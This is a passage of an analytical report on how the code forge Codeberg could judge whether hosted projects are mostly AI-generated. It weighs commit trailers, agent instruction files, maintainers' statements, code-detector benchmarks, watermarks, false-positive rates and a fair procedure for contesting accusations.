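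Agents can also appear as the commit's author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that Copilot's cloud agent is the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. By default, Claude Code lists the person as author and Claude as co-author. The order of the names therefore depends on the tool and isn't evidence of who did more.

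The Copilot commits also link to a full log of the session, which is much more useful to a moderator, who can read in it what the person asked for and what the agent changed. Codex keeps detailed logs too, but Robbes and colleagues found that outsiders cannot open them, so a moderator would need the maintainer's help.

Some developers choose to keep a clearer record. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) recommends naming Claude Code as the author of the commits it makes, so that only hand-written commits carry the developer's name. If a maintainer does this consistently, the commit history shows roughly how much of the code came from Claude Code and how much was written by hand.

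Linux developers disagree about whether tags for AI assistance are useful. In a July 2026 mailing list thread on simplifying them, Christian Brauner called such a tag useless and argued that if a tool contributed significantly, the commit message should explain this in a paragraph. Hellwig (2026) replied that the useful attributions are those that include the actual script that changed the code. They were discussing the kernel's own records, but the point also applies to Codeberg, where a sentence like "Claude wrote the parser and I wrote the rest" would help a moderator far more than a tag.

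Trailers are stronger evidence when they cover most of a project. Suppose 9,000 of a program's 10,000 current lines come from commits with Claude trailers. Claude wrote less than half of the program only if people wrote more than 4,000 of those 9,000 lines. That is possible but unlikely, and the maintainer could explain how it happened. If only 3,000 lines come from such commits, the trailers don't show whether the program is mostly AI-generated. People may have written many of the 3,000 lines, and Claude or another tool may have written many of the other 7,000.

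### Instruction files

Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Codex and many other agents use AGENTS.md for the same purpose. These files typically explain how the project is organized, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, teams can also share settings by committing a .claude folder to the repository. These files and settings show that somebody expected agents to work on the project, but not how much the agents wrote.

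In the first GitHub study, Robbes and colleagues could identify no AI-assisted commits in 35% of the projects with instruction files. About 22% had never changed the files after adding them. Among projects that did have AI-assisted commits, the number and length of the instruction files were almost unrelated to the share of commits that were AI-assisted, with correlations of 0.1 at most (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). So having more or longer instruction files is hardly better evidence that a project is "mostly" AI-generated.

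The contents of these files may still matter. If CLAUDE.md states that agents write all the code in the repository, a moderator should take that seriously. But agents often write these files themselves, as Robbes and colleagues point out, so the statement may not be the maintainer's own. An owner might also add AGENTS.md to help outside contributors, or to tell their agents what to leave alone.

### The size and pace of commits

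Agents tend to make larger commits than people. In the older GitHub projects, Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit added 30 lines and the median human commit 10. But the two groups overlap heavily. A quarter of the human commits added more than 42 lines, and so did between a quarter and half of the AI-assisted ones. Commits above that size are therefore at most twice as common among AI-assisted commits, so exceeding it is only weak evidence that a particular commit was AI-assisted. A very large commit may be a program that somebody wrote offline over several years and then uploaded.

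In the newer projects, commits without AI traces added a median of 29 lines, almost three times as many as in the older projects. The researchers find it implausible that people suddenly began to write so much more, and suspect that many of these commits contain unmarked agent work. Moderators therefore have good reason not to treat a lack of traces as proof that a person wrote the code, but they can't tell from this result which commits contain agent work.

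Commit rate is more convincing evidence when it is extreme. One developer had 110 new repositories with agent traces in the sample, more than Microsoft. Every project in the sample had at least 100 commits, so these repositories received at least 11,000 in about seven months, or roughly 50 a day. Bots and other contributors may have made some of them, but it is unlikely that one person made the rest by hand. An ordinary commit rate proves nothing, because some developers in Demirer and colleagues' study were already prolific before they adopted agents.

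Under Codeberg's guideline on resource use, pace may count against a project even if nobody can show who or what wrote the code.

### What maintainers say about their own projects

A specific statement from the maintainer is the strongest trace. The maintainer was there when the code was written and, on Codeberg, has something to lose by admitting to heavy AI use. If the maintainer states in the README that Claude wrote nearly all of the program, a moderator would normally need no further proof.

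Many statements are less specific. "Built with Claude" could describe a program that Claude wrote alone or one whose author occasionally asked it for advice. A README may be out of date if people have since rewritten the code. A developer who is excited about AI may exaggerate its part in the work, and even a sincere estimate can be poor. These problems justify asking the maintainer a follow-up question, but not ignoring the statement.

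Denials deserve less weight than admissions, because a maintainer who wants to stay on Codeberg has a reason to deny heavy AI use. A policy that permits AI contributions doesn't show that the project has received any.

The table ranks the traces by how much they help to show that AI wrote most of a project.

| Trace | What it establishes | Weight as evidence of "mostly" |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's specific statement about the whole project | The person who knows most believes AI wrote most of the code | Strong, usually enough |
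| Agent named as author or co-author of the commits behind most current lines | An agent took part in most of the code | Fairly strong |
| Pace far beyond what the people involved could manage by hand | Probably heavy use of automation | Moderate |
| A few commits with trailers | An agent took part in those commits | Weak |
| CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or a settings folder | Somebody expected agents to work on the project | Very weak |
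| AI code review, or a policy that permits AI | AI may comment on code, or contributors may use it | Practically none |

### The Open Slopware list

*Open Slopware* is a public list of free software that its editors consider "tainted" by LLMs, with suggested alternatives. The spring 2026 version continues an earlier list by a group called gen-ai-transparency, whose Codeberg repository was no longer available. The editors ask readers not to use the list to harass developers. They give their evidence for most entries, so the list is a good test of what happens when any trace of LLM use counts.

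Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, is on the list because its repository contains settings folders for Claude and other agents. The note-taking program Joplin and the password manager Bitwarden are listed because they have a CLAUDE.md file. The only evidence given for the media framework GStreamer is a single "Claude commit". The search engine SearXNG and the monitoring tool Uptime Kuma are listed because their developers use Copilot for code review, which adds no AI code unless somebody adopts its suggestions. The entry for the networking tool NetBird cites a privacy policy that lists OpenAI as a service provider.

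These entries make sense for readers who want to avoid AI altogether, but they fall far short of showing that a project is mostly AI-generated, as Codeberg's clause requires. In the newer GitHub projects, the median AI-assisted commit added 42 lines. One commit that size is about 0.02% of a 200,000-line program. Claude would have to add about 4,800 such commits to have written half of the code.

Some entries cite statements by the developers, but most are vague. The README of the photo editor RapidRAW credits "the support from Google Gemini", and the policy of the error tracker GlitchTip mentions plenty of AI assistance. Both show that the developers used AI, but not how much of the code it produced.

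The entry for ntfy, a notification service, is the only one that gives a line count. It quotes a description of version 2.18.0 as "14,997 added lines of code [...] written by Cursor and Claude". If the description is the maintainer's own, as it appears to be, AI almost certainly wrote most of the new code in that release.

But it doesn't show that ntfy as a whole is mostly AI-generated. The AI share is 27% if the program also contains 40,000 lines written by people, and 60% if it contains only 10,000. A moderator would also need to know how many of the added lines are still in the program. Because the editors shortened the quotation, the moderator should read the original, which may also cover deleted code or human review.

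Chardet may be the list's best case under Codeberg's clause, although the editors include it because of the license dispute. The maintainer's account of version 7.0.0 covers the whole program, so a moderator would not need to calculate what share of it was AI-generated.

### The cost of being open

If Codeberg relies on traces, it will mostly catch people who were open about their methods. Suppose two projects are each 80% AI-generated. One maintainer leaves Claude's trailers in the commits and explains in the README how the work was done, so a suspicious user can gather evidence against the project in a few minutes. The other maintainer discloses nothing and the repository has no traces, which leaves the user with almost nothing to report.

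The choice of tool can have the same effect without any dishonesty. Someone who uses Claude Code with its default settings probably leaves a much clearer record than someone who uses Codex with its defaults.

*Open Slopware* shows that disclosing LLM use already counts against projects. It lists the video player mpv, the media server Jellyfin and the graphics library Mesa because of statements in their own contribution guidelines. It lists the text library HarfBuzz because a core developer "enthusiastically discloses" using LLMs. A project whose developers used LLMs in the same way but kept quiet about it could easily have stayed off the list.

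Developers have their own reasons to keep records. Tietze recommends them to teams that review their agents' commits or need an audit trail, and those benefits don't depend on a forge's AI policy. But under Codeberg's rule, a project can lose its hosting because of the same records. Tax offices deal with a similar conflict by comparing what people declare with what their employers report. Codeberg can't make such a comparison because AI companies don't tell forges which projects their customers are working on.

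If maintainers respond by disclosing less, the people the clause is meant to protect will lose useful information. A company that wants to reuse a program needs to know which parts may have no copyright owner, and a cautious user may want to check generated code more carefully. Moderators would also have weaker evidence, because the remaining traces would come mainly from people who hadn't heard of the rule.

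Codeberg's guidelines weaken the incentive to hide AI use, at least for users who have read and trust them. Maintainers of small experiments or projects with active communities risk little by disclosing AI use in the README. The incentive to hide it is strongest for maintainers of large, heavily generated projects with few users, the projects Codeberg most wants to identify.

SourceHut's ban has the same weakness, even though it penalizes lying. Codeberg could do better by promising never to open a case based on trailers or instruction files alone. It would give up very little, because a few trailers and a CLAUDE.md file can't show that a project is mostly AI-generated.

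## Whether people or software can recognize machine-written code

If a repository has no trailers, settings files or statements about AI, a moderator can judge only the code. In the clearest test so far, programmers could not tell generated functions from human ones. Detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote the code, do much better on code that resembles their training material but often fail on other code.

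### What programmers notice

*Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports an April 2023 test in which 44 developers with three to five years of experience each judged 20 short functions. Half the functions came from GitHub projects and half from ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. The researchers had removed all comments. The Python group was right 50% of the time and the Java group 49.75%, no better than chance. Participants attributed 59% of ChatGPT's functions to people and 42% of people's functions to ChatGPT.

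The two kinds of code did differ on average across about 510,000 pairs of functions written for the same tasks. ChatGPT's Python functions averaged 8 lines, compared with 14 for people's, and its function names averaged 18 characters, compared with 14. ChatGPT usually built the name from the task description, as when it wrote `add_request_response_pair` where the original developer had written `append`. One participant had noticed that ChatGPT chose long variable names. But a small average difference is little help in judging a single function, because plenty of people also like long names.

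These results don't reliably predict how well a moderator would do in 2026. GPT-3.5 is outdated. A moderator can also see a whole project, including its comments and history, which should make the task easier. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust an accusation based only on how the code looks.

People also disagree about what generated code looks like. *Editrail* (2026), a paper on students' use of AI, quotes an instructor who finds generated code "too beautiful and concise" compared with students' code. Reviewers for the Linux desktop GNOME have the opposite complaint.

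### The GNOME rule

Extensions are small programs that add features to the GNOME desktop. Reviewers check each one by hand before it appears on GNOME's extensions site. GNOME's *AI and GNOME Shell Extensions* (December 2025) announced a rule against submissions with unnecessary code that indicates AI generation. Javad Rahmatzadeh, the reviewer who wrote the announcement, sometimes spent more than six hours a day reviewing over 15,000 lines of code.

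Rahmatzadeh noticed many needless try-catch blocks, which tell a program what to do if an operation fails. In his example, the code checks that a standard function exists, calls it, and prepares for an error, although the function always exists. That takes seven lines where one would do. The blocks did indicate AI-written code, but he knew this only because the developers told him when he asked.

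Linux Pro Magazine's *Gnome Says No to AI-Generated Extensions* quotes the signs of AI-generated code listed in GNOME's rule: a lot of unnecessary code, inconsistent style, calls to functions that don't exist, and comments that serve as prompts for an LLM. Developers may still use AI to learn or to complete code, but according to Notebookcheck, they should be able to justify and explain what they submit.

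Some signs are better evidence of AI authorship than others. Beginners also write unnecessary code, and projects with several authors often have an inconsistent style. A call to a nonexistent function is more suspicious because LLMs sometimes invent functions, but a person may have remembered the function from an older version of the library. A leftover prompt is the best evidence that somebody used an LLM, although it may concern only the few lines below it.

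Most of the signs indicate poor quality more directly than AI authorship. In *An Open Letter to AI for Generating GNOME Shell Extensions* (July 2026), Rahmatzadeh listed common mistakes for AI models to avoid, including needless checks, empty placeholder functions and comments that explain basic syntax. He added that most extension developers could benefit from the same advice, whether or not they use AI. It's FOSS's *AI Slop Keeps Flooding GNOME Extensions* reports that poor AI-generated submissions kept coming after the December rule.

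Judgments of code quality are unreliable. The Decoder describes a study in which project maintainers reviewed code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

GNOME's rule can work despite this uncertainty, because a reviewer who rejects a badly written extension can be wrong about who wrote it and still keep out poor code. Codeberg's clause concerns authorship and sets no standard of quality, so a moderator who used GNOME's signs could wrongly remove a beginner's hand-written program and keep a polished one that an agent wrote. The signs may also become less reliable. Rahmatzadeh told a reader who wanted labels for AI-assisted extensions that unnecessary lines are easy to spot now, but may not be in the future.

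### How detectors work

Most of the detectors in recent tests are classifiers, which learn from labeled examples. To build such examples for *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected human code from public datasets. For much of the machine-written code, they had an LLM turn a human sample into instructions, then had LLMs write new code from those instructions. This gave them human and machine code for similar tasks, so a detector could not succeed just by learning which tasks people tend to work on.

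The detector splits each sample into tokens, which are words, symbols or parts of words. A language model converts the tokens into a list of numbers, and a final step converts that list into a probability that a machine wrote the sample. During training, the detector compares this probability with the correct label and adjusts the model to reduce the error, going through the whole collection several times. After training, it flags any new sample whose probability exceeds a threshold, often 50%. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more generated code through.

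Some classifiers also learn from groups of three samples: a starting sample, another of the same kind, and one of the opposite kind. If *d* stands for the distance between two samples' lists of numbers, the training penalty is

max(*d*(same kind) − *d*(opposite kind) + 1, 0).

The penalty disappears only when the opposite sample is at least one unit farther away than the similar one. Over many examples, the penalty pushes human and machine code apart, but it improved Droid's detector only slightly.

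A second type of detector tests how predictable the code is to an LLM. The LLM reads the code one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability of each token. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, as if the LLM had faced two equally likely options each time. If every probability were one tenth, it would be 10. LLMs tend to choose likely tokens, so their output usually has low perplexity, but so does simple human code.

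DetectGPT, a detector designed for prose, uses another model to make small changes to a text, then measures how much less likely the text becomes. Machine-written text usually loses more probability than human text. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) describes a version for code, AIGCode Detector, which combines the code's perplexity, the variation in perplexity among the altered copies, and burstiness, or how unevenly the surprising tokens are spread. Such detectors do not need a large set of labeled code, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

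The third method, stylometry, measures features a person can name, such as the length of names, the number of comments and blank lines, and how deeply blocks are nested. *Is This You, LLM?* (2024) treats it as part of the older problem of identifying which programmer wrote a piece of code. A fairly simple statistical model can combine the features and show which ones mattered most. That would help on a forge, because a maintainer can respond to "your function names are unusually long" but not to a bare score of 0.87.

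### Why code is harder than prose

Much of a program is predictable whoever wrote it, because programming languages have stricter rules than prose about what may come next. For example, people and LLMs will usually continue `for (int i = 0; i <`, the start of a very common kind of loop, in much the same way. Programmers also share standard solutions for tasks such as opening a file, and often copy them from documentation.

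Formatters make code by different authors look more alike, but they seem to make detection only a little harder. In *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024), which covered only GPT-3.5, accuracy fell slightly when all samples were run through the same formatter. Formatting doesn't change names or the choice of operations, and *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) also found that variable names were important for distinguishing machine-written code from human-written code.

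LLMs learned to program largely from human code, which can make their code hard to distinguish from it. The StarCoder models were trained mostly on open-source code, and in one of AICD Bench's tests, the best detector mistook 48% of their samples for human work.

Detectors made for prose do badly on code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them and attributed their poor results to differences in grammar and meaning between code and ordinary language. In *Droid*'s tests, the commercial detector GPTZero correctly identified only 53% of human-written samples, so a moderator who relied on it would wrongly suspect nearly half of human code.

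### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar code

Droid's main detector, trained on code from 43 models in seven programming languages, separated human from machine code with an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But the test samples came from the same sources as the training samples. When the researchers trained the detector on only one language or one kind of code, its scores on other code fell sharply.

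AICD Bench is larger, with two million samples from 77 models in nine languages. Its researchers trained detectors on Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithmic problems like those in programming contests. They then tested the detectors on other languages and on research and general-purpose code.

The SemEval-2026 Task 13 competition used a similar design. It also asked teams to identify the family of LLM that wrote a sample and to recognize mixed or disguised code (Skurla, Macko and Simko, *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). About 457,000 of the 500,000 training samples for the basic human-or-machine task were in Python (*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports one team's results.

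| Detector | F1 on familiar code | F1 on less familiar code |
|---|---|---|
| Droid, trained only on general-purpose code | 0.99 | 0.54 on algorithmic problems, 0.76 on research code |
| Droid, trained only on Python | 0.99 | 0.80 on C and C++ |
| Chauhan and Nur | 0.99 | 0.85 on a test that included new languages and kinds of code |
| Average of AICD Bench's detectors | 0.63 | 0.42 on new languages, 0.20 on new kinds of code |

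The studies calculate F1 in slightly different ways, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. AICD Bench's scores are low partly because its researchers wanted to show that the test was usable, not to build the best detector. Chauhan and Nur's result suggests that better training helps a lot. But even their detector did much worse on the final test than on familiar material, and a forge hosts many kinds of software that no benchmark covers.

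In the human-or-machine test in *AICD Bench*, all the detectors wrongly flagged some of the same human samples, but no generated sample got past all of them. The researchers found nothing typical of LLMs in the flagged human code and concluded that it differed from the human code in the training data. A programmer with unusual habits may therefore be more likely to be falsely accused than one who writes conventional code.

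Detectors seem to handle new models better than new kinds of code. AICD Bench describes an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, with 210,000 samples in ten languages from ten models. Some trained detectors scored above 0.80 there on code from models they had not seen. But neither Droid nor AICD Bench includes code from Claude, the first tool that Codeberg's clause names, and their only OpenAI models are versions of GPT-4o. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) does cover two small Claude models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5. The benchmarks also consist mostly of separate samples, whereas a coding agent can read the rest of a project and imitate its style.

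Code that is certainly human is also becoming harder to find. Patterson and colleagues used a collection published in 2019, before LLM coding tools were common, so their test lacks newer libraries. *SIEVE* (2026), a tool for collecting code from GitHub, includes a classifier trained on "human" code from repositories created after January 2024. Some of that code probably came from LLMs, in which case some of the classifier's training labels were wrong and its test counted some correct answers as mistakes.

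### Code with more than one author

Patterson and colleagues tested detectors on mixed code. They took 4,196 Python files written by people and had three LLMs replace parts of them, which made 17% of the lines AI-generated. The detectors had to label each line.

Droid's detector flagged nearly every line, so it caught at least 98% of the AI lines, but between 73% and 98% of the lines it flagged were human-written, depending on the model and the type of line. AIGCode Detector did better, but its best F1 score was only 0.56. The test put Droid's detector at a disadvantage because its developers had trained it on samples of at least six lines. Even so, a moderator who added up the lines it flagged would conclude that almost all of a file was generated when the true figure was 17%.

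AICD Bench included a label for hybrid code, meaning human-written code that an LLM had completed or rewritten. The best detector it tested classified 58% of these samples as fully AI-generated and 39% as hybrid. Most of the misclassified samples were human programs that an LLM had rewritten, so labeling them AI-generated is arguably reasonable, but doing so hides the human contribution, which a moderator may need to consider.

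### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an LLM provider adds to the model's output. In a common design, the provider's software uses a secret key to split the possible next tokens into two halves and makes the LLM slightly more likely to choose from one of them. The split changes at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can later count how often the code uses a token from the favored half.

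Code without a watermark should use tokens from the favored half of the vocabulary about half the time. If 130 of a passage's 200 tokens come from that half, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in 50,000. Watermarking has an advantage over other detection methods because its false positive rate follows from the design and doesn't depend on a collection of human samples.

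Watermarks are weaker in code than in prose because a program often allows only one correct token at a given point. Suppose only 40 of a program's 200 tokens involved a free choice, and 26 of those came from the half of the vocabulary that the watermark favors. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 4% of the time, whereas the same proportion across 200 free choices would be much stronger evidence of a watermark. Later editing also weakens the pattern.

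A forge cannot add a watermark afterwards, because only whoever runs the LLM controls its choice of tokens. Codeberg would need Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers to watermark the code their LLMs generate, and either share their keys or offer a way to check for the watermark. People who run an LLM on their own computers could leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark would be very weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

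### How many flags would be right

Even a good detector can produce many false accusations if mostly generated projects are rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 projects are mostly generated, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 800. It correctly flags 180 projects and wrongly flags 40, so about 18% of its flags are wrong.

If only 50 of the 1,000 projects are mostly generated, the same detector correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags about 48. Only about half of its flags are right, although the detector is no worse than before. In general, if *p* is the share of projects that are mostly generated, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

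share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

To make 95% of flags right with 50 generated projects in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.25%.

Published scores can obscure this problem because test sets often contain a much larger share of generated code than a forge might. In SIEVE's test, slightly more than half of the samples were generated, and 93% of the classifier's flags were right. The results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the human samples. With the same error rates, fewer than 40% of its flags would have been right if only 5% of the samples had been generated.

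High accuracy can also be misleading. In SemEval's task of identifying which LLM family wrote a piece of code, humans wrote 88.4% of the samples, so a detector that always answered "human" would be 88.4% accurate. Chauhan and Nur found that ordinary training produced a detector with the same accuracy that was nearly useless at recognizing the LLMs.

Nobody knows how many of Codeberg's projects are mostly AI-generated. If 5% of its more than 300,000 repositories were, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 14,000 of the others. Codeberg's decision not to scan at scale therefore looks sensible.

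A detector would be more useful on projects that already look suspicious for other reasons. If half of 100 reported projects were mostly generated, the detector in the example would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag two or three. But this assumes that the reports and the detector make independent mistakes. If a user reports a project because its code looks strangely neat, and the detector flags it for the same neatness, the flag adds very little evidence.

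Detectors are better at estimating overall AI use than at judging particular projects. If the detector in the example flagged 220 of 1,000 projects, its known error rates would imply that about 200 were mostly generated, but not which ones. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a detector to study overall AI use across GitHub.

### From functions to a project

Most detectors judge short pieces of code, such as single functions. A moderator might run one on every function in a project and call the project mostly generated if it flagged more than half. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector would flag about 20 functions in an entirely hand-written project with 400, so a list of flagged functions can look damning even when none of the code was generated.

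The moderator could correct the total for the detector's error rates:

estimated share generated = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the detector flags 200 of the 400 functions. If it catches 90% of generated functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the formula estimates that 53% of the functions were generated, slightly more than half. But the 5% is an average from a benchmark. If this maintainer's unusual style raised the false positive rate to 30%, the same 200 flags would imply that only 33% of the functions were generated. The moderator can't learn the false positive rate for this maintainer's code without already knowing who wrote some of it.

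Checking more functions does not solve this, because functions in one project often share an author, a language and a set of habits. A detector that is wrong about one may therefore be wrong about many others for the same reason, whereas random errors would largely cancel out over 400 functions.

Code written partly by people and partly by AI adds another source of error. Suppose people wrote 30% of a project's functions, AI wrote 30% and the other 40% are hybrid. At its error rates, AICD Bench's best detector would label about 49% of the functions fully AI-generated, when only 30% are. Whether the project breaks the rule depends on how much people contributed to the hybrid functions, which the detector doesn't measure.

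Functions also differ in size, so half of a project's functions may contain far less than half of its code. The detectors in AICD Bench read at most 512 tokens of a sample, which may be only part of a long function. AICD Bench also left out very short samples and tried to exclude settings files, so the published scores are weak evidence of how well detectors work on those parts of a project. A moderator who uses a detector at all should treat its flags as suggestions for which files to ask the maintainer about.

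## How moderators can decide a case and how a project can contest it

News reports and public discussions up to early December 2026, more than four months after the vote, mention no removal, warning or moderator's ruling under the clause, and no later guidance. Codeberg may have contacted some owners privately, and a short exchange in its chat rooms or issue tracker could easily go unreported. But if it had removed a well-known project, somebody would probably have written about it.

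The silence has several possible explanations. Codeberg said it would not delete projects en masse, so it may be going slowly on purpose. The rule may also work as a deterrent, and one participant in *Codeberg new LLM policy* expected its mere presence to keep most such projects away "with zero enforcement whatsoever". Or the moderators may be busy with spam. Another participant guessed that 50–75% of the accounts created each day are spam, and that many of them stay up. If so, the volunteers who moderate have little time for disputes about authorship.

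Some developers have reacted without waiting for a ruling. *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (K, 2026) reported in August that the web browser Helium had removed its mirrors from Codeberg following the two new rules. It is unclear which rule mattered more. Removing a mirror also disrupts a project little, because the mirror is only a copy of a project hosted elsewhere.

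In the forum thread *Haskell on Codeberg*, by contrast, a developer announced a shared home on Codeberg for projects written in Haskell, and warned that the site's policy on LLMs and cryptocurrency makes it the wrong place for some of them. GHCup, which installs Haskell's compiler and related tools, moved there anyway. People in the thread complained about Codeberg's outages and about scattering Haskell projects over several sites, but nobody objected to the AI rule.

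### From a report to a decision

Most cases will probably start with a user report. According to Codeberg's *Contact* page, in a version from shortly before the vote closed, people should use the site's report buttons or send an email explaining how the material violates the terms. Codeberg promises to investigate every report but says not to expect updates. It generally avoids acting on reports that involve only rumors or behavior on other sites, partly to protect itself from manipulation and accusations of libel.

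That policy should stop a case from starting just because people on social media call a project AI slop. But a blog post in which the owner describes how Claude wrote the program is evidence about a project on Codeberg, even though the post is on another site.

Codeberg runs on the forge software Forgejo, which lets users report repositories and is designed to keep reported content available for review even if its owner deletes it. The developer floss4good later added buttons that let administrators delete reported content or lock an account. Both actions are drastic, so a fair procedure needs several steps before an administrator takes either.

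A moderator should first save a full copy of the repository, because an owner can rewrite its history and remove every trailer. Codeberg normally keeps removed data for about 30 days before permanently deleting it, so a moderator who opens a report two months late may find only the cleaned-up version. The moderator should then check resource use, which may settle the matter under the older rules. GitHub also reserves the right to delete repositories that put too much strain on its servers, but only after advance notice.

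If the case does depend on authorship, the moderator should ask the owner before deciding. cyrneko describes a software project whose maintainers respond to suspicious contributions by asking whether the contributor used AI for any part of the work, including the description. They reject the contribution if the answer is yes, and discuss whether they believe the contributor if it is no. cyrneko argues that the aim is trust between people rather than perfect detection.

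Asking first would suit Codeberg too. The clause allows some generated code, so it would be better to ask which parts of the program an agent wrote, and how much of that code people have since replaced, than to ask the broader question "Did you use AI?"

### Five invented projects

The projects in this table are invented, and the outcomes are predictions based on the clause and the guidelines.

| Project | Main evidence | Likely outcome | Remaining doubt |
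|---|---|---|---|
| New podcast player | Claude trailers on 380 of 400 commits; builds running all day | Codeberg restricts the builds, then probably asks the owner to move | Whether using fewer resources would be enough to stay |
| Ten-year-old image viewer | Maintainer says Codex writes nearly all new code | Stays, at least for now | Which guideline takes priority |
| Script for renaming photos | README says Claude wrote it | Codeberg tolerates it | How many such scripts one person may upload |
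| Hand-written chat server | Claude trailers on some outside contributions | No action | How much unmarked generated code it contains |
| Accounting library | A user finds the code suspiciously neat | Moderator closes the case | It may be generated after all |

If the commits with Claude trailers also account for 22,800 of the podcast player's 24,000 current lines, the project breaks the clause unless the owner can show that people wrote a large part of those lines. The project also fits several items in the guidelines' least welcome group.

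If the player's heavy CI/CD use runs on Codeberg's own CI service, Codeberg can restrict or withdraw that access instead of removing the project. The player would then be a generated side project that uses few resources, which the guidelines discourage but probably tolerate. The clause would still forbid it, so the owner would depend on the moderators choosing not to enforce it.

The image viewer's long history from before LLMs protects it under the guidelines, but its maintainer's heavy use of LLMs makes it possibly unwelcome. Codeberg has not said which guideline takes precedence.

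The answer under the clause is clearer, at least today. Suppose the viewer had 80,000 lines in June 2022, when the first widely adopted LLM coding assistant appeared, and nobody changed it until the maintainer started using Codex in 2025. Codex has since written 60,000 lines, 10,000 of which replaced old ones. The program now has 130,000 lines, of which 70,000 predate such assistants, so people wrote at least 54% of it. A moderator can establish this from the dates in the history, even if Codex left no trailers.

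But if Codex adds another 3,000 lines a month, it will have written more than half of the program in less than four months. The maintainer would be working exactly as before, with nothing to mark the change. The sensible outcome is to judge the viewer by its history for as long as people still maintain it, because Codeberg mainly objects to projects that nobody else cares about. A maintainer who wants to be sure would need Codeberg to confirm this in writing.

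The evidence is strongest for the 150-line script, because the README establishes who wrote it. That evidence also matters least, because Codeberg has said it will probably tolerate such scripts even though they break the clause. It is less clear whether Codeberg would tolerate them in large numbers. An account can hold 100 repositories before its owner has to request more, so one person could upload 100 generated scripts without using much storage. That would look a lot like the dumping ground for single-use software that Codeberg says it doesn't want to be.

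Suppose 6,000 of the chat server's 90,000 lines come from commits with Claude trailers. Even if Claude wrote all of them, that is less than 7% of the project. For the project to be mostly generated, AI must also have written more than 39,000 of the 84,000 unmarked lines. The guidelines also protect maintainers who accepted generated contributions. If the chat server's own policy forbids generated code, the contributors who sent it are at greater risk than the project.

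The report against the accounting library contains only an opinion about style, with no trailer, statement or settings file. The moderator should close the case without contacting the owner, unless the library also uses unusual resources. An agent may have written the whole library and left no trace. Codeberg would then be hosting a generated library that causes no visible trouble, which is better than questioning everyone whose code looks neat.

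GitHub uses a similar mix of evidence to decide whether a project breaks its policy on abusive synthetic media, such as fake sexual images. It looks at the project in context, including its configuration, README, marketing and linked sites. But GitHub is judging what a tool is for, which its owner usually has to advertise, whereas an owner has no need to advertise who wrote the code.

### False accusations and the burden of proof

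When Codeberg announced the vote, it described false accusations of LLM use that were insulting but did not threaten anyone's hosting. Under the clause, the same suspicion can lead to a report that puts a project's hosting at risk. Reporting also takes almost no effort, so someone with a grudge against a maintainer can easily misuse it.

Codeberg should therefore bear the burden of proof. It wrote the rule and wants to enforce it, and an innocent owner cannot prove that AI didn't generate most of a project. If the burden were reversed, an owner without records could lose to a false accusation.

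The owner knows how the code was produced, but Codeberg doesn't. German civil courts deal with this kind of imbalance through the *sekundäre Darlegungslast*, or secondary burden of presentation. If one side has to prove something that only the other side can know about, the burden of proof stays with the first side, but the other side may not simply deny the claim and has to give a reasonably detailed account.

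Codeberg could borrow this idea. Once a moderator has specific evidence, such as the podcast player's trailers, the owner should explain it. For example, the owner could say that they wrote the code and let Claude make the commits, and support this with a session log. If the owner doesn't reply, the moderator decides on the existing evidence, but should not treat silence as a confession, since volunteers go on holiday and miss emails. The accounting library's owner would have nothing to explain, because a neat style is not specific evidence.

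How sure should a moderator be? It depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the probability that the project is mostly generated, *W* the harm of wrongly removing a project that isn't, and *K* the harm of keeping one that is. Removal does less harm on average only if *pK* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *K*).

If a wrongful removal is four times as harmful as a wrongful stay, the moderator should be more than 80% sure before removing a project. The ratio is a value judgment, but four seems modest for most projects. Removal breaks links, separates the code from its bug reports and publicly suggests that the owner lied. Keeping one more generated project takes up some of Codeberg's disk space. If the project is expensive to host, *K* is larger, but then the moderator can usually apply the rule on resource use instead.

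An opinion about style will rarely justify 80% confidence that a project is mostly generated. Suppose 30% of comparable new projects are mostly generated, and that the neatness the user noticed appears in 60% of those and 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 such projects, 180 generated ones and 210 others would look neat. The chance that the accounting library is mostly generated therefore rises from 30% to 46% (180 of 390), so the accusation is still more likely to be wrong than right.

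### What an owner can show

Old code is the easiest to defend, but commit dates don't prove its age. Git stores whatever date the developer's computer supplies, so an owner can backdate a commit. It is much harder to fake the time the commits reached the forge, or a copy of an old release in somebody else's archive. If an archived release from 2020 contains most of the present code, no modern coding agent wrote that portion.

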